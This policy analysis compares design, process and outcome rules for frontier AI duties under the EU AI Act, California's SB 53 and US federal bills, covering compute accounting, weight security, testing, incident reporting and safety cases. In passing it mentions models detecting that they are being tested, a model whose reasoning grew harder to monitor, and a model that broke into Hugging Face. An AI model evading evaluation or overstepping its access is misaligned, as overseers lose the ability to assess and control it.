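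## Which kind of rule suits which frontier AI obligation

The best kind of rule differs from duty to duty because some results are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Outsiders can read a summary of training data, for example, but they can't observe a catastrophe that a good risk assessment prevented. The table covers six duties, and its last column is a judgement based on the evidence from banners, cars, audits and AI tests.

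| Obligation | Present rule | Kind now | Cheapest letter-only response | What would expose it | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models are covered | AI Act: high capability, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; SB 53: above 10²⁶ | Mainly a numerical threshold | Leave discarded runs and helper models out of the count | Itemised accounts; tests of the released model | Threshold with fixed accounting rules, plus a power to designate capable models |
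| Assessing severe risks | AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks; SB 53: publish and follow a framework | Process | Write a framework that no result could breach | Asking in advance which result would stop a release | Process rule, with a regulator able to reject a weak assessment |
| Testing models | AI Act: evaluate with state-of-the-art methods; SB 53: summarise risk assessments | Process | Test briefly and with little effort | A second team testing the same version | Outcome limits for common failures; independent tests for rare dangers |
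| Securing model weights | AI Act: "adequate" protection; SB 53: describe the approach | Outcome without a test (EU); process (California) | Install standard controls with generous exceptions | An attack by hired testers | Short list of controls, plus the attack |
| Reporting incidents | AI Act: without undue delay; SB 53: within 15 days | Design | Read the definition narrowly, or search the logs badly | Victims, whistleblowers, planted incidents | Design rule with a wide trigger, plus a test of detection |
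| Summarising training data | AI Act: "sufficiently detailed" summary on a set form | Design | Tick the top range and describe sources by type | Court records; the developer's other filings | Detailed form, plus a lookup service that the regulator tests |

### Coverage and the counting of compute

A developer can avoid a law's duties altogether by staying outside its scope. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, the strictest duties apply to models with "high impact capabilities" and to models that the Commission designates as equivalent. Capabilities take time to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

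A developer above that line can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Below the line, the Commission must justify designating the model. The count therefore largely determines who bears the burden of proof, so a developer near the line has a good reason to keep the count low.

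Compute is a convenient proxy for capability because it rises with capability and a developer can estimate it before training ends. But a developer can often reduce the official count without making the model less capable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes several kinds of work that a narrow count would omit. A developer may train a "teacher" model and have the new model learn from its answers, a technique called distillation. The developer may also train several versions and keep only the best. The hypothetical developer below does both.

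| Work on the model | Operations (×10²⁴) | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Training the teacher model | 3 | – | 3 |
| Versions trained and discarded | 4 | – | 4 |
| Work done only to reduce risks | 0.5 | – | – |
| Total | 14.5 | 7 | 14 |

The EU's threshold is 10 in these units, so the same model is below it on the narrow count and well above it on the broad one. In a real case, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this left out the cost of R1, the stronger model V3 had learned from. No legal duty depended on that figure, but a legal threshold would give other developers a reason to count the same way.

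Casper and colleagues propose seven principles. The main one is to count all the computing and technical spending that went into a project, including discarded versions. Developers could leave out models and data that others had released free of charge, because their cost is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing its own half-finished model, continuing to train it, and leaving out the earlier spending, so regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months.

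Developers could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data. Otherwise a safety test could push a model over the threshold, and the rule would discourage testing. But training a model to refuse criminal requests may also make it better at following instructions, so developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. They could use reasonable estimates where they lack exact figures.

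The remaining principles concern the thresholds. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the rules applying to any model that exceeds either one. If there were only one threshold, a developer could avoid it by switching between human-written data, which costs a lot of money but uses no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. They also want regulators to update the thresholds regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

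The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a narrower count that excludes discarded versions. This has some merit, because a clumsy developer could cross a broad threshold after many failed attempts and still have a weak model. But the broad count is safer if such a developer can contest the presumption, as it can in the EU. The Act's preamble already counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, though it does not mention discarded versions.

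Counting rules probably matter little for the biggest developers, whose newest models should be far above any of these thresholds. They matter more for companies that distil a strong model into a cheap one. A capability test would catch such models more directly, but it could not replace the threshold, because somebody would have to test every model to find out which ones the law requires developers to test. Developers hoping to avoid being covered by the law would also want a low score. It is therefore sensible for the EU to combine a threshold with a power to designate models. When designating a model, the Commission must also consider criteria including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*.

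### Weight security: a list of controls or hired attackers

The purpose of a security rule is to keep anyone without permission from getting a model's weights, because somebody who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. It is hard to observe whether the rule has worked. A skilled thief may leave no trace, and a year without a known theft may only mean that nobody competent tried.

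A design rule would list controls, such as encrypting the weights, requiring two people to approve any copying, recording every access and limiting how fast data can leave the building. An inspector could check the list in a few days. But the developer could satisfy most of it with little effort by storing the encryption keys on the same server as the weights, keeping access records that nobody reads, or exempting the research team because approvals slow it down.

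Security certificates have a similar weakness. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 27001, an international information security standard, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. ISO 27001 is a process rule that requires a company to have a system for managing security risks but leaves many decisions about particular controls to the company.

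An outcome rule would test the developer's security through simulated attacks. The regulator could have the developer store a decoy file, as large as the real weights and behind the same protections, and give a team of professional attackers six months to get it out. If they succeeded, for example by finding the keys on the server, the developer would fail even if it had met every listed requirement. Finance has a precedent in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo tests, at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems.

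A successful attack proves that the protection was inadequate, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it was adequate. If three independent teams all fail, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on a team's chance of success is still 63%. Hired attackers also cannot legally bribe or threaten an engineer, while a foreign intelligence service could do both and may spend years getting an agent hired. Passing the test would therefore be poor evidence of safety against the most dangerous thieves.

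Some listed controls work even against attackers whom no test can imitate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 10 megabytes per second, a thief could copy it out in just over two days. If the hardware capped the outgoing flow at 0.1 megabytes per second, the theft would take about 230 days, and the developer would have many more chances to notice it. An inspector can measure the cap directly, and if the cap covers every route out, the developer has little room to comply only on paper.

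The best rule would therefore combine a short list of such controls with regular test attacks. The regulator should keep the dates secret and choose the attackers itself, because auditors in the Gujarat trial underreported pollution when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. The attackers' findings would also have to stay secret, because they would help real thieves find weaknesses, so the public would learn only whether the developer had passed.

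Giving outsiders access also creates risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020 that came through third parties. This risk is a reason to vet the testers and use a decoy, but not to skip the test, because real attackers may try to break in anyway. California should also make developers report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt yet, because the regulator could otherwise miss the clearest evidence that a developer's security had failed.

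### Risk assessment and testing

For severe risks, an outcome rule based on counting harm comes too late, so some form of process rule is unavoidable. To stop developers from making empty promises, a regulator could require each developer to file a statement, before testing begins, of which results would make it delay or cancel the release. The statement would take little effort to write. If a developer promised only "appropriate measures", the regulator would see that it had no plan. The developer also could not reinterpret its promise after seeing the scores, as critics accused OpenAI of doing over GPT-5.3-Codex.

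The filing would help only if the regulator could reject a bad one, because developers would otherwise have the usual reason to promise little.

The AI Act requires testing methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This makes it hard to defend an obviously outdated test, but it does not settle how long testers must try or how many attempts the model gets. A simple remedy would be to have an outside team test the same version, and to apply the stricter safeguards if either team's score crosses the threshold. The developer would then gain nothing from testing less thoroughly. It would sometimes have to add safeguards because of the outside team's mistake, so it would need a quick way to challenge a result.

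Outcome limits suit failures that are common enough to count, such as leaking a customer's confidential data. They suit dangerous abilities less well, partly because models may detect that they are being tested and partly because a single successful attacker can do enormous damage.

### Incident reports and training-data summaries

Punishing developers for the number of incidents would encourage them to find fewer. Reporting works better under a design rule that defines incidents broadly, includes near misses, and starts the deadline when the developer has reason to believe something happened. Even with a perfect definition, though, developers cannot report events that nobody noticed.

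An outcome test could measure what share of incidents a developer detects. Suppose the regulator secretly adds records of 20 invented incidents to the logs and the developer finds 12. The estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise, but it shows that the search misses many cases. The invented records would have to look real, or the developer's software could learn to spot them.

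The EU's present rule has a more basic gap. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article reporting that it was unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. If the intrusion falls outside the Act, better enforcement would not fix this, and the legislature would have to extend the duty to models under development.

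Training data is the easiest of the six to regulate with a design-based rule, because the regulator can put its questions on a form. OpenAI disclosed much more in its European form than in its Californian filing under AB 2013. But a novelist still cannot learn from such a form whether a developer used her book. She could find out from a lookup service, which the regulator could test by drawing 100 works at random from the developer's own files and checking that the service finds them. Developers would resist, since each correct answer might lead to a lawsuit, and the test would miss files that the developer had also hidden from the regulator.

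### What the EU AI Office can do

The EU has the strongest powers now in force over most of these duties. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the escalating powers that the AI Office has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It can demand technical documents, training-data summaries and reports on models. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require a developer to comply, add safeguards, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. Developers face the same maximum fine under the Act for refusing information or access as for breaching their other duties.

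Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may test a model only after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It may do so if documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Act does not provide for routine testing of every new model.

Once the Office decides to test a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

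The logging power helps against developers that tune models to a test, because a developer that cannot see the Office's questions cannot train its next model on them. Carmakers, by contrast, knew the speed for every second of the old driving cycle. The rules on experts are stricter than Illinois's rules on auditors, because the Commission chooses the expert and must consider any contract the expert had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months.

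The Office started with documents, sending its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggested and showed that the Office expected providers to have used the preceding year to prepare.

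This is a reasonable first step because the Office needs to know what developers have done before it decides what to test. But if enforcement stopped there, a developer could satisfy it with well-written paperwork. Christoph warns that this would use up the EU's credibility and benefit nobody.

### Whether 36 people can run outcome tests

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before the powers took effect. In Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026), a Commission official said the Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose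 models by 2030.

As a rough calculation, suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a thorough test of one model takes six people ten weeks. The 20 tests would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 people working a full year. The unit's 36 people could just manage this if ten of them could do everything else, including reading the documents, following up incidents and defending decisions in court. They could not also retest each model whenever the developer changed the filters.

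The present staff could therefore support outcome tests of a few duties at a few developers, but not a general system of numerical limits. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, quoted by Soares, likewise wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Outside help would let the same staff do more. The Office has a scientific panel of 60 experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For example, a whistleblower who reports that a developer ran its biology tests for only an afternoon can save the testers weeks of searching.

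Qualified people may be harder to find than posts to put them in. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The 12-month rule on contracts will exclude some of them, because the people who know most about testing these models have often worked for the companies that make them. A strict reading of the rule would protect independence but leave the Office with fewer good experts.

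Outcome rules also need a numerical threshold, which the Act does not provide. If the Office found that a model helped with a dangerous task in 4% of attempts, it would still have to argue that 4% was inadequate. Early decisions will probably be slow for this reason, but later ones could rely on them.

### Outside reviews and disclosed judgement calls

Several proposals aim to make process rules more effective without setting such numbers. The Carnegie Endowment's "trust but verify" report, by Ziosi, Singer and others, argues that California can improve its law through how it implements it. The state still has to decide how detailed a frontier AI framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The report also says that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It urges caution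 because a government that acts too early may lock in rules that do not work. That risk is a better reason to leave safety techniques open than to leave frameworks vague, since a vague framework produces little evidence for later laws.

Third-party reviewers would check whether developers keep their promises. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. They study compliance reviews and give reasons to expect some benefit. Staff tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and they may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

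In the most ambitious version of the review, an accounting firm and technical experts would inspect internal reports, interview staff and examine the systems once a year, and the company would delay some releases until it had fixed the main failings. In the "minimalist" version, an accounting firm would read public documents and organisation charts, and the company would announce that a review had taken place. A developer could advertise either as an independent review, so a law that requires one has to specify what the reviewer sees and what happens after a bad result.

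Cost is a fair objection for smaller companies, because part of the expense is the same regardless of company size, but a weak one for a developer with billions in revenue. False reassurance is the more serious problem, since the public may take a clean compliance review to mean that the model is safe.

The EU's Code of Practice identifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant. Martino Lena's proposal for a public list of judgement calls addresses this gap. For example, OpenAI found before releasing GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating its underlying good behaviour as the main safeguard. That was a decision about acceptable risk, and under the proposal OpenAI would have to label and justify it as one. The Office could then compare developers and see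 which ones regularly make the riskier choice.

The list would take little effort to produce, and regulators would not need to know the right answer. But because the list would not prescribe choices, a firm could still make a bad one and defend it. Its main use may be to prepare for stricter rules, since the Office would learn which choices matter before trying to prescribe them.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

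A safety case comes closer to an outcome rule. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the developer must argue that the system is safe enough in a stated setting, not just show that it followed good practice. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s cast doubt on detailed design rules, which had not encouraged companies to think through the safety of the whole system.

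In their example for an AI model, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No test can directly show that the risk is below this threshold. Showing it from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer has to build the case from smaller claims, such as that the model cannot complete a step every such attack requires, and support each with tests.

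That example relies on the model being too weak to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected more capable models to need a different argument, based on safeguards or on the model's own behaviour, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make such an argument reliably. OpenAI has since rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, so it can no longer argue that the model is too weak to do serious harm, at least in that area.

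Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write and nearly as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. A regulator without expert reviewers would struggle to reject a 300-page argument written by the model's developer. One partial remedy is to pay a second team to challenge the argument and to publish the objections that the developer could not answer.

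Legislators could also borrow the effectiveness duty in Article 8(1) of the Digital Markets Act and make developers show that their measures achieve each obligation's aim. This duty would suit obligations with a clear aim. A developer that stores encryption keys beside the weights could hardly show that encryption was protecting them, and one that missed half of the planted incidents could not call its search effective. The duty would suit risk assessment less well, since developers and regulators do not agree on what makes an assessment of an unprecedented danger effective.

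Developers would object, as Apple did over its fees, that they could not know in advance which measures would be enough. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing examples of measures they accept. The EU's current arrangement gives developers too much certainty if signing the Code becomes a substitute for performance. According to Christoph, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

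The Commission has one tool that works like a limited effectiveness duty. A developer can settle a case by making binding commitments, and the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks them, if measures the Commission requested prove ineffective, or if the model's risks change significantly.

### The federal bills

The three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would give the federal government stronger powers over AI than any state has. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

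| Bill | Who tests | What a developer must meet |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

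None of them would override stronger state laws. By contrast, an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, included a clause pre-empting state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an outcome-based regime because models would have to meet safety standards before the company could use them, even internally. Testing before internal use would have covered the kind of model that broke into Hugging Face. Evaluators who work inside a company also see what staff do, which no published framework shows, though they may grow sympathetic to people they see every day. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU.

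The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Either limit would raise the measurement problems described above. A developer would benefit from leaving discarded runs out of its accounts if inputs were capped, or from scoring low on tests if capability growth were capped. CAISI would need fixed accounting rules and its own tests before it could enforce these limits.

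Another part of the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is an outcome rule that applies only after harm has happened, so developers have no advance test to prepare for. It would suit break-ins and other moderate harms, where a victim can identify the cause and the developer can pay. It would do less to prevent a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, because the company could not lose more than it had.

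All three proposals depend on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval requirement run by CAISI would bind developers only as far as the agency could keep up with their releases. It adds that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new private industry. The number of models also makes government testing plausible, since a well-funded agency could manage twenty tests a year.

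Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. Regulators could use the time to hire staff and write the tests, but developers would release several generations of models in the meantime.

The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If developers can choose and pay their auditors and no one repeats the audits, the system will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old audit system.
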